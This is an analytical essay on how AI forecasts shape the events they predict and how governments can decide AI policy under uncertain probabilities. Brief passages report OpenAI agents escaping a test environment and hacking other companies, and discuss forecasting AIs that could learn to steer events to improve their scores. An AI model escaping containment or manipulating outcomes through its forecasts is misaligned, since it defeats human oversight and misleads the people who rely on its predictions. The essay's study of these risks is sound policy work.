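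Governments often act at a threshold, which breaks the continuity. Suppose a regulator inspects every laboratory if the announced risk is above 30%, and inspections cut the true risk from 40% to 10%. No single announcement can be accurate, because the true risk is 40% if the regulator announces 30% or less and 10% if it announces more. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing at random between two almost equal figures. Here the regulator would announce 30% two-thirds of the time and slightly more than 30% otherwise, and accidents would follow about 30% of its announcements. These forecasts would be calibrated but nearly useless, because the true risk is never close to 30%. Publishing the risk both without inspections (40%) and with them (10%) would be more helpful.

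A self-fulfilling forecast can have the opposite problem, which is that more than one answer is correct. Suppose there is a 10% chance that two rival countries race to build powerful AI if their officials think a race unlikely, and a 90% chance if they think it likely. The officials believe whatever the leading forecaster publishes, so 10% and 90% are both correct forecasts. If the forecaster first publishes 45%, officials will think a race unlikely and its chance will be 10%. If the forecaster first publishes 55%, the chance will be 90%. In either case, the forecaster can then move to the new figure and build a good record, even though the first forecast helped determine which future occurred.

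Some self-fulfilling forecasts leave an honest forecaster no choice about what to announce. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a milder case, where the true chance becomes a weighted average of the forecast and the chance the event would have had without it. With equal weights and an original chance of 20%, announcing 60% would raise the true chance to 40%, and the only correct announcement is still 20%. More than one forecast can be correct only if, somewhere in the range, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true chance by at least one point.

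### Moore's law as a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Sarma and colleagues report that the American chip industry's association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that companies, investors and governments could coordinate. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software at about the same time, and each supplier has to guess when the others will be ready. Moore himself called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep to that pace would fall behind.

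This is unusually good evidence, since companies wrote the forecast into their plans. We still cannot tell how fast chips would have improved without the forecast, because competition would have rewarded better chips anyway.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that shared forecasts of AI could help coordinate safety research and regulation in the same way. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a chip supplier that missed the date lost sales, whereas a laboratory that falls behind on safety research may lose nothing until there is an accident. A common date helps people who already want to be ready by then, but it doesn't give others a reason to prepare.

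### Talk of an AI race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race for strategic advantage could encourage developers to neglect safety and make governments less willing to cooperate, even if nobody was racing yet. They suggested describing AI as a shared project instead. They argued that these effects were likely but did not measure them.

Later research documents the language better than its effects. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare one text from each of three movements: people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, people who want to speed up AI development, and critics of AI's present harms. They conclude that all three present AI's path as fixed, which narrows the range of policies that seem available. One text per movement is thin evidence, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say that the critics' text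 treats AI as something people can reshape or refuse.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of official AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach suggest a "lock-in" effect, in which investments create a need for returns and promises create a need to keep them. This could explain why race talk persists once it has begun. But we can't tell from the documents whether the language led to the spending or officials wrote it to justify spending they had already decided on.

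The same difficulty arises in American politics. Truthdig's commentary *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the Trump administration treats technological primacy as a matter of national security, which lets it oppose any slowing of American AI as strategically dangerous. If so, fear of China supports the policy, but that fear would also be useful to an administration that disliked regulation for other reasons.

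Whether a forecast of a race can cause one also depends on what each side gains from restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, expectations determine the outcome only in a middle range of risk. Below that range, the firms race whatever anyone predicts, so a forecast of a race is correct but doesn't cause it. Critics of race talk therefore need to show that restraint would last if both sides expected it.

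### Evidence of readers and evidence of decisions

Some forecasters have an audience. Within a few weeks of publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that its website had drawn almost a million visitors and that it had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In May, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat had recently interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says only that Vance "appeared to reference" the scenario.

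The rest of the interview, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #117* (2025), gives little sign that the scenario changed Vance's mind. Vance expected a relatively slow pace of change and thought truck drivers would keep their jobs, whereas *AI 2027* has AI surpassing people at every task within about two years. When asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said, "I don't know", explaining that China might not pause.

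People at the company in *AI 2027* give much the same reason for not stopping, which is that their Chinese rival is two months behind. Reading the scenario might therefore have strengthened Vance's fear of losing to China, an effect it was not meant to have. But at a summit in Paris in February 2025, before the scenario came out, Vance had already argued for building quickly over worrying about safety.

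The evidence about laboratories is no stronger. A talk at OpenAI shows that some employees wanted to hear the argument, but not that the company changed a plan. Kokotajlo believes that ideas that sounded exaggerated when the scenario appeared are now often discussed as realistic in the industry, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian news report that draws on the *Washington Post*. Rapid AI progress alone could have caused that change. Several company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, but by then OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and more than a thousand AI workers had asked for help in pacing development. The scenario, published the previous year, was at most one of several causes.

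*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast AGI within a few years. A contributor to an online discussion, *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, says the essay probably helped to cause Project Stargate by making Republicans take AI more seriously. Stargate is the data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners launched at the White House in January 2025. Ivanka Trump read the essay, but no document or official connects this to the decision to launch Stargate.

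Better evidence would be an official or executive citing the forecast as the reason for a particular action, ideally one they had opposed before reading it. Researchers could also give a scenario to a randomly chosen half of a group of officials, then ask the whole group to decide the same hypothetical case. This would isolate the effect of reading the scenario, though people may decide differently when real money is involved.

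AI systems may also read these forecasts, since developers train them on public text. The same discussion cites research finding that language models behave worse after training on text about badly behaved AI. It also cites an OpenAI experiment in which later reinforcement learning quickly removed the effect of documents about well-behaved AI. According to the post reporting the experiment, expectations of bad behaviour fade too. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, doubts that such writing matters much, but in case it does, he has funded about five thousand AI-written novels in which AI goes well.

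### Scoring a warning that people heed

Suppose a forecaster warns of a 40% chance of catastrophe, governments respond, and nothing happens. The warning may have prevented a disaster, or the forecaster may have been wrong from the start and be using the response as an excuse. To make the forecast testable, the forecaster has to say beforehand how likely the catastrophe is with a response and without one.

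Suppose the forecaster puts the chance at 10% with a response and 40% without one, while a sceptic puts it at 5% either way. The table shows the probability each assigned to what then happens.

| What happens | Forecaster | Sceptic | Whom the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments respond, no catastrophe | 90% | 95% | Sceptic, by about 1.06 to 1 |
| Governments respond, catastrophe | 10% | 5% | Forecaster, by 2 to 1 |
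| No response, no catastrophe | 60% | 95% | Sceptic, by about 1.6 to 1 |
| No response, catastrophe | 40% | 5% | Forecaster, by 8 to 1 |

A quiet year after a response is almost no evidence of whether the warning was a false alarm or saved people. If the forecaster had published only the 40% figure, they could have made up the 10% figure afterwards.

A series of similar warnings is more informative. If nobody acts on ten warnings of 40% each, and none of the ten disasters happens, the forecaster can't claim that a response prevented them. If the warnings were right and the events independent, the chance of that result would be only 0.6% (0.6^10). Comparing heeded warnings with ignored ones is less reliable, because governments may heed the most serious ones, just as frightened governments signed more treaties in the earlier example. The climate scenario RCP8.5 raises the same problem on a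 larger scale, since nobody can say how much warnings based on it helped the world avoid it.

The forecaster also has to define a response in advance. Kokotajlo (2026) made a start on this in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, given to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. Kokotajlo said that the leading companies had talked about pacing AI but had not meaningfully done it, and that if they did, progress towards automating AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI would visibly slow. Kokotajlo also cited estimates that the two companies use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%.

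These two measures are more useful together, because a slowing trend alone could not show whether the companies had slowed deliberately or hit unexpected technical obstacles. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the companies cut the share to 10% and progress slowed, a missed date would be weak evidence against those forecasts. If they kept spending half and progress slowed anyway, the forecasts would have overestimated the pace of progress.

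*AI 2027* gives no probability for either of its two endings, so they do not provide such a test. The AI Futures Project has come closer by inviting sceptics to make conditional bets, for example on what would happen if AI began improving itself very rapidly in 2027 or 2028. A similar bet could depend on whether governments had acted by a given date.

### Whether forecasters should consider the effects of publishing

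Scoring rules such as the Brier score are designed to give forecasters the best expected score when they report their honest forecast. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that these rules can fail when forecasts affect events. In the accident example, the honest forecast of 26.7% has an expected Brier score of 0.196, where lower is better. Announcing 32.5% would lower the true chance to 23.75%, so the forecast would be wrong but its expected score would improve to 0.189. The score improves because the higher forecast frightens the laboratories, which makes accidents rarer and therefore easier to predict.

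A forecaster judged only on accuracy may not care which way events go. Perdomo gives an example in which announcing 0% makes an event happen 1% of the time and announcing 100% makes it happen 99% of the time. Either announcement scores far better than one near 50%, so the forecaster scores best by pushing the probability to an extreme. This matters more as AI systems take over forecasting, because a company that trained a system only to score well could be training it to influence events. Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally have such systems ignore their influence on the world. Failing that, they want the systems to choose self-consistent forecasts that lead to good outcomes over those that lead to bad ones. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts the chance of a bank run, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent because each is correct once published. The Brier score is the same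 for 10% and 90%, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer 10%, which makes a run less likely.

People have argued about this mostly in response to *AI 2027*. Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, objected that it made catastrophe look inevitable without pointing out where people could change the outcome. In an interview for Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang added that a friend in AI safety had found it depressing. By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that the *AI 2027* team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence. He said recommendations would come later and would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. In a footnote to the scenario, quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, the team also denies trying to make the prediction come true.

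A forecast can change events whether or not its author wants it to, so good intentions don't answer Huang's objection. But most of Huang's suggestions still let forecasters report exactly the probabilities they believe. Forecasters can point out which decisions would change the path, or hold the forecast until they can publish recommendations with it.

Changing the number itself is harder to defend. If a forecaster believes a risk is 20% but announces 40% to frighten governments into acting, a minister may value a treaty at twice its true worth and take the money from something more useful. Readers who discover the exaggeration will also discount the next warning. But when several forecasts would each come true if published, reporting one's belief does not settle which to publish. The forecaster can then publish how the probability depends on what officials expect, such as a 10% chance of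 a race if they expect restraint and 90% if they expect a race, though newspapers may print only the 90%.

The AI Futures Project published its recommendations in 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to tportal, the plan proposes an international agreement to delay AI more capable than any human until 2040, and public access to the advanced models that companies now keep for internal testing. Kokotajlo expects that an American president will one day panic about AI, and hopes such ideas will already be part of the public debate by then. On Lawfare's podcast, he also urged anyone with a plan for AI to write it as a scenario, because many plans fail when someone works through the details.

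The group now forecasts what will happen without a slowdown and also campaigns for one, which gives it a reason to make a future without a slowdown look dangerous. Readers can check for this bias most easily in its dated forecasts of AI's abilities, because those dates will arrive whether or not anyone adopts the plan. Its estimates of how likely a catastrophe is are much harder to check.

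## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can check the estimates of how dangerous it is. They could act on their best estimate, plan for several futures without assigning them probabilities, work with a range of probabilities, or ignore the odds and look for actions that would help. The choice among these approaches matters less when one policy does well across a wide range of probabilities.

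### One decision under several rules

Suppose a government has three options for regulating the most powerful AI. It can wait, impose strict rules now, or pass a law whose strict rules start only after a trigger, an observable event agreed on in advance. The government doesn't know whether AI will advance slowly or fast. The losses below are invented and combine the harm from AI with the cost of the rules.

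| Policy | Loss if AI advances slowly | Loss if AI advances fast | Expected loss if fast progress has a 30% chance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| Strict rules now | 30 | 20 | 27 | 30 |
| Rules set off by a trigger | 5 | 40 | 15.5 | 20 |

The trigger policy takes a little effort even if AI advances slowly, because somebody has to watch for the event that triggers its rules. If AI advances fast, the policy does worse than strict rules because its rules start later.

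A government that trusts its forecasters will choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. If the chance of fast progress is p, waiting has an expected loss of 100p, strict rules 30 − 10p, and the trigger policy 5 + 35p. The trigger policy beats waiting if 5 + 35p < 100p, so p must be above 5/65, or about 8%. It beats strict rules if 5 + 35p < 30 − 10p, so p must be below 25/45, or about 56%. If one forecaster puts the chance at 15% and another at 50%, the government doesn't need to settle their disagreement, because the trigger policy has the lowest expected loss at both estimates.

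A government without any probabilities could choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. That would be strict rules, with a worst-case loss of 30, compared with 40 for the trigger policy and 100 for waiting. A serious weakness of this method is that the government would make the same choice even if fast progress had a one-in-a-million chance.

A government could also compare regrets. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for that future. If AI advances fast, for example, the trigger policy has a loss of 40 and the best policy, strict rules, has a loss of 20, so the trigger policy's regret is 20. That is its largest regret in any future, while the largest is 30 for strict rules and 80 for waiting. A government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible will choose the trigger policy.

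A wrong probability does damage only if it leads to a wrong choice. Suppose the government believes the 30% figure and chooses the trigger policy. If the chance was really 5%, waiting would have had an expected loss of 5, compared with 6.75 for the trigger policy, a difference of only 1.75. If the chance was really 80%, strict rules would have had an expected loss of 22, compared with 33 for the trigger policy, a difference of 11. Underestimating the chance is the more worrying mistake, since forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

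In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) recommend that analysts first look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably across many futures. The analysts then ask how likely a particular danger would have to be to justify abandoning that policy. In the paper's climate example, how fast to cut emissions in the near term depended mostly on the probabilities of severe damage and of a highly variable climate. Lempert and colleagues admit that the method is still subjective, because analysts choose which models, inputs and policies to compare.

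### What would overturn the choice

The government may be as unsure of the losses as it is of the probability. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance of fast progress at which the trigger policy has the lowest expected loss | Policy with the smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% to 56% | Trigger |
| The trigger fails half the time, and fast progress then costs 100 | 14% to 33% | Strict rules |
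| Strict rules cost 10 instead of 30 if AI advances slowly | 8% to 20% | Strict rules |
| False alarms raise the trigger policy's loss from slow progress to 25 | None | Trigger |
| Every loss from fast progress is ten times larger | 0.8% to 11% | Strict rules |

The trigger's reliability matters most to a government that minimises regret, which should switch to strict rules once the trigger fails more than one time in six. For a government that minimises expected loss, the trigger policy is still the best choice at some probabilities until the trigger fails about 78% of the time.

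Minimising maximum regret can select a policy that never has the lowest expected loss. If false alarms make the trigger policy's loss 25 when progress is slow, it still has the smallest maximum regret. But whatever the chance of fast progress, either waiting or strict rules has a lower expected loss.

The last row could represent an official who thinks fast progress could kill a large part of humanity, not just cause expensive disruption. With the same 30% forecast, that official should choose strict rules.

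### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether scenarios should have probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, which it treated as equally sound. Using them, it projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the following century, where the top of its previous range had been 3.5°C. Ha-Duong (2006), in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures*, explains that the increase had little to do with new science. The IPCC had combined a new high-emissions scenario with its existing upper estimate of how strongly the climate responds. Readers could not tell how likely warming of 5.8°C was.

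*What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) called for an assessment of how likely such warming was. Schneider expected that without probabilities, people would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. Two months later, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) answered that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Grubler and Nakicenovic had both worked on the IPCC's scenarios. They doubted that anyone could give reliable probabilities for social and economic trends in the late twenty-first century, and no method for this had enough support to pass the IPCC's review.

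Other researchers soon produced estimates anyway. One group gave 90% confidence limits of 1.1 to 4.5°C for the same period, and another found a range of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Both ranges exclude 5.8°C, which helps someone deciding how high to build a sea wall. But their rough agreement doesn't show that either range is right, since both groups could have made the same mistaken assumptions about the economy.

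The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) set out both positions. Schneider's side had argued that if experts do not assign probabilities, officials will do so themselves, without the techniques that control for known biases. Lempert and colleagues had answered that officials tend to believe the expert probabilities that suit their existing values. Both claims are probably true, so publishing probabilities reduces the bias from officials making their own estimates but not the bias in which expert estimates they believe.

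Van Vuuren and colleagues left probabilities out of the newest climate scenarios because calculating them takes subjective judgements that researchers do not widely share. Yet they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", and they expect people to consider their highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. They have therefore ranked the scenarios roughly, without numbers.

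*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) repeats the designers' warning against taking their "Medium" scenario as the most likely outcome, but people looking for a single number may well do so. Hausfather and colleagues recount that when the designers dropped the old worst case, President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG". He was treating a scenario as a forecast, much as Schneider had feared people would.

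### Scenarios without probabilities in AI policy

Sarma and colleagues take a position close to Grubler and Nakicenovic's. They recommend using AI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to choose the best policy for one predicted date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues argue that AI planners should likewise pick scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to handle without preparation.

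Several organisations already work this way. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, which describes the approach of the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions, so strategists should test each strategy against several plausible futures. The Centre for Future Generations chose its five scenarios partly to provoke thought, and wants policymakers to test strategies against them too. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British Government Office for Science built five more scenarios from six major uncertainties. It left out any new British policy so that officials can add one and ask what would change. The scenarios overlap, and the office expects the real future to contain elements of all five, so asking for the probability of each would make little sense.

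Testing policies this way helps identify measures that are useful no matter when powerful AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues list government expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon. Scenarios alone are not enough to decide whether to adopt these requirements, because the requirements help in some futures and do harm in others. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge the danger of basing decisions on the worst scenario, since fear of catastrophe could justify almost any amount of spending.

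Critics object that choosing which scenarios to plan for already ranks them by likelihood. An asteroid that destroyed every advanced chip factory would matter a great deal and would be hard to handle unprepared, but AI planners leave it out because it is very unlikely. The same judgement can determine which policy a government chooses when it is less clear whether a scenario should be included. Suppose the three-policy example also included a future in which AI advances too suddenly for any trigger to work, so that waiting and the trigger policy both lose 100 and strict rules lose 40. The trigger policy's largest regret would rise from 20 to 60, and a government that minimises its largest regret would switch to strict rules, however unlikely that future was.

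Planners can reach a less drastic answer by using probabilities. If ordinary fast progress has a 30% chance, the trigger policy has the lowest expected loss as long as the chance of the sudden future is below about 14%. The objection is therefore correct, but planners only need to know whether the chance of the sudden future is nearer 1% or 30%, which doesn't require a precise estimate.

Planners sometimes reply that they choose scenarios for plausibility, which is supposed to be a broader test than probability. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether people treat the two differently. They showed 264 people, recruited online, diagrams of what drives COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, along with a recent figure for each. Participants then gave a high and a low value for a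 later date. These values had to be "probable", "plausible" or "surprising", depending on the participant's group.

Asking people for plausible values instead of probable ones widened their ranges little, if at all. For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was £66,000 to £85,000 for probable values, £83,000 to £100,000 for plausible values and £174,000 to £213,000 for surprising values, depending on how complex the diagram was. The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was just statistically significant for house prices (p = 0.039) but not for deaths, although the paper's abstract reports no significant difference. Asking for surprising values widened the ranges for both, but the answers about deaths varied so much that a few enormous guesses may explain much of the effect there.

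The participants were not experts, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real scenario workshop can last for days. Wider estimates are also not necessarily better. Still, the experiment gives planners a reason to doubt that asking for "plausible" futures will produce any they would have dismissed as improbable. Planners who want to hear about the sudden future should ask what would be surprising.

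### Ranges of probability

Ha-Duong suggests a middle option between assigning a future a single probability and assigning it none. In possibility theory, a future's degree of possibility is an upper limit on its probability. If fast AI progress has a possibility of 0.4, its probability may be anything from 0 to 40%. Someone with this view would refuse to bet on fast progress at any odds, because its probability might be zero. They would bet against it only if a win paid more than two-thirds of the stake, because their chance of losing might be as high as 40% (0.4 / 0.6 is about 0.67).

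Setting only an upper limit on a scenario's probability addresses one of the reasons that planners at Shell gave for avoiding probabilities. Adam Kahane, who worked on the company's scenarios, pointed out that any detailed scenario has almost no chance of happening exactly as written. An upper limit can express how far-fetched a scenario is without implying that it has some minimum chance of coming true. It wouldn't address Kahane's other complaint, that people seize on numbers and ignore the ideas.

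In the three-policy example, an upper limit of 40% is enough to reject strict rules, because the trigger policy does better at any probability below 56%. It isn't enough to reject waiting, which is the best policy if the probability is below 8%, so the government also needs a lower limit. If its advisers can agree only that the probability is between 10% and 50%, the trigger policy is the best choice across that whole range.

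A wider range may not settle the choice of policy. The government could then compare each policy's highest expected loss within the range. Between 10% and 80%, the highest expected losses are 80 for waiting, 29 for strict rules and 33 for the trigger policy, so the government would choose strict rules. Anyone who can persuade the government to widen the range can therefore change its policy, and people will argue over the limits much as they argue over single figures.

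Ha-Duong also proposes a rule for choosing scenarios. One scenario should be so realistic that nobody would bet against it, and in a set of three, the two extreme scenarios should each have a possibility of about one-third. Readers who assume that all three are equally likely, as Schneider feared they would, will then not be clearly wrong. The rule is sensible for communicating with such readers but poor for preparing for disasters, because it would leave out a catastrophe that has at most a 5% chance.

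### Drexler's case for options over odds

Drexler thinks that people who can influence the future should spend less time on its probabilities. In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, he writes that "odds are for spectators" and that participants weigh options. A participant starts from a good outcome and works backwards to what it would require, whereas a spectator starts from the present and estimates where events will lead. For example, superintelligent AI could exploit any flaw in the world's software. Safety from such attacks requires software that is proven secure, which in turn requires AI that can produce such proofs on a large scale.

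Drexler complains that any future in which people solve several unprecedented problems looks unrealistic, so nobody works out how to reach it. His complaint also applies to forecasts, since a good outcome may be unlikely partly because nobody has planned for it.

His argument depends on the large assumption that people will be able to steer superintelligent AI. He reasons that if they cannot, nothing else will matter, so a practical plan should assume that they can. The plan may also assume that steerable AI will help to solve the remaining problems. He denies that this is optimism, because he is describing what success would involve, not estimating how likely it is.

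The method is good for finding options but cannot be used to choose between them. Suppose people have a 50% chance of learning to steer superintelligence and, if they do, a 40% chance of a good outcome. A safety project would raise the first chance to 60%, while a defence project would raise the second to 60%. The overall chance of a good outcome would be 0.6 × 40% = 24% with the safety project and 0.5 × 60% = 30% with the defence project. Now suppose the chance of learning to steer superintelligence starts at 10% and the safety project raises it to 20%. The overall chance would be 0.2 × 40% = 8% with the safety project and only 0.1 × 60% = 6% with the defence project. A funder who can afford only one project needs the odds to choose between them, even though the funder is a participant.

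If we assumed success, we would also miss the safety project's benefit, because the project adds nothing in futures where people can already steer AI. Drexler wants people to work towards steerable AI, but his assumption doesn't help us decide how much of the budget that work should get.

*AI optimization not options or optimism*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Drexler leaves out another route to success, a treaty that slows development until people know how to proceed safely. The omission is easy to repair by treating a treaty like any other option and working backwards to what it would need, which includes verification tools.

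Drexler's most practical suggestion, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is that analysts can prepare plans that leaders need not endorse until circumstances force them to act. When the old consensus breaks down, the plans will be ready even if leaders never asked for them. This suggestion does not assume that AI can be steered.

### Triggers in practice

A trigger policy adds a signal for when to start such a plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signals that should make governments reconsider any plan based on slow progress. One is AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also suggest tracking how well AI reasons about unfamiliar problems, how much companies spend on training, whether productivity is rising, and what AI can do that affects national security.

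Each policy would take effect on a signal suited to it. Security measures should respond to what an AI can do in tests before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for measured effects on jobs, but governments would have to build the programmes beforehand, since setting up retraining or better unemployment insurance takes years.

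Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because they think thresholds are hard to specify in advance and the right response depends on circumstances. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. But their version of a trigger is weaker than the one in the three-policy example, because a government that promises only to reconsider may then do nothing.

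AI companies have tried a stronger version called an "if-then commitment", in which a company promises that if its AI reaches a certain dangerous ability, it will have certain protections in place or stop. Anthropic published the first major policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them.

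The companies have kept some of these promises. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also raised its risk rating for such weapons, which most forecasters had not expected. These steps made the models harder to misuse without stopping the companies from selling them.

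Promises to stop have proved less durable. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally whenever its protections fell short. OpenAI did pause training in July 2026, but only after its agents had escaped and hacked other companies. A company that stops after a visible incident may not stop when a test only suggests that one could happen. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would make one such promise law, binding competitors too.

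Triggers can fail because the warning comes too late. Suppose the length of software task that AI can complete doubles every four months. Evaluators take two months to publish a result, and the government then takes ten months to put its rules into force. In those twelve months the task length will double three times, to eight times what it was. If the government wants rules in place before AI can complete a 160-hour project, or four working weeks, it has to set the trigger at 20 hours. A lower trigger will also produce more false alarms, which can make the policy worse than its alternatives.

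Infrequent reviews add to the delay. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues described AI as far below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September it was scoring 94%. An agency that reviewed the evidence every April would not learn of this until April 2027.

People may also disagree about whether the event has happened. Suppose AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code, and coding takes up 40% of its researchers' time. A critic could say the laboratory has automated 90% of its engineering, while the laboratory could say it has automated only 36% of its research (0.9 × 0.4). They would agree on the facts but disagree about whether the laboratory had passed the 50% threshold. Outsiders may not have those facts, because laboratories have commercial reasons to keep them private.

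Even with a clear and timely signal, the people in charge may refuse to act. The rules start to impose costs when the event happens, and a government that fears a foreign rival will be under the most pressure to delay them once AI has become more powerful. If the trigger has an 80% chance of getting past each of these three obstacles, and the obstacles are independent, it will work only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The range of probabilities that favours the trigger policy then shrinks from 8–56% to about 14–33%.

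### Writing out what happens next

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, October 2025), Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a way to find such failures before adopting a policy. The policy's supporters have to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step they ask what happens next, and whether every company, government and official has already done whatever best serves its interests. If anyone in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the supporters have to explain why.

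This tests one plan in detail, whereas scenario planning explores many futures. Turner and Kokotajlo apply it to the goal of beating China to AGI. Anyone writing a story about this has to decide what the United States does with its lead during the year before China catches up, and supporters of the goal often have no answer. They also test the idea of making AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, the leading company must decide whether to keep using an AI that it may not control, with a Chinese rival close behind, and the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that decision. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that liability could help against other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI.

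The exercise also changed their plan. They had wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing the story, they noticed that much of the technology needed to verify such an agreement did not exist, so they added a crash programme to build it. The small grants for verification have not closed this gap, and people can easily miss it when they propose only that the two countries agree.

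A persuasive story is not enough to justify a policy. Turner and Kokotajlo compare it to a builder's blueprint in a bid for a contract, which the client needs to see but shouldn't accept just because it exists. A story also doesn't show which parts its writers are sure about, and writing it may make them overconfident. For a modest policy, they suggest asking how likely the future is in which the policy would matter, and how far the writer had to depart from the expected story to get there. The method therefore still uses probabilities. Kokotajlo estimates how likely policymakers are to adopt his *AI 2040* plan, and Lawfare reports that he has already revised the figure.

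The trigger law in the three-policy example would need changes to survive this test. Suppose evaluators announce that an American model can complete 20-hour tasks, and the law's strict rules are due to start. The company disputes the result, having already built a stronger model that no outsider has seen. Its competitors say they will slow down only if it does. Members of Congress who supported the law before it restricted anyone now hear that China is a few months behind, and they postpone the rules. To reach a better ending without anyone acting against their interests, the writer has to go back and change the law so that it gives evaluators access to unreleased models, specifies which test counts, and applies the rules to every leading company at once. The law should also make the rules start unless Congress votes to stop them, so that they take effect even if Congress cannot agree.
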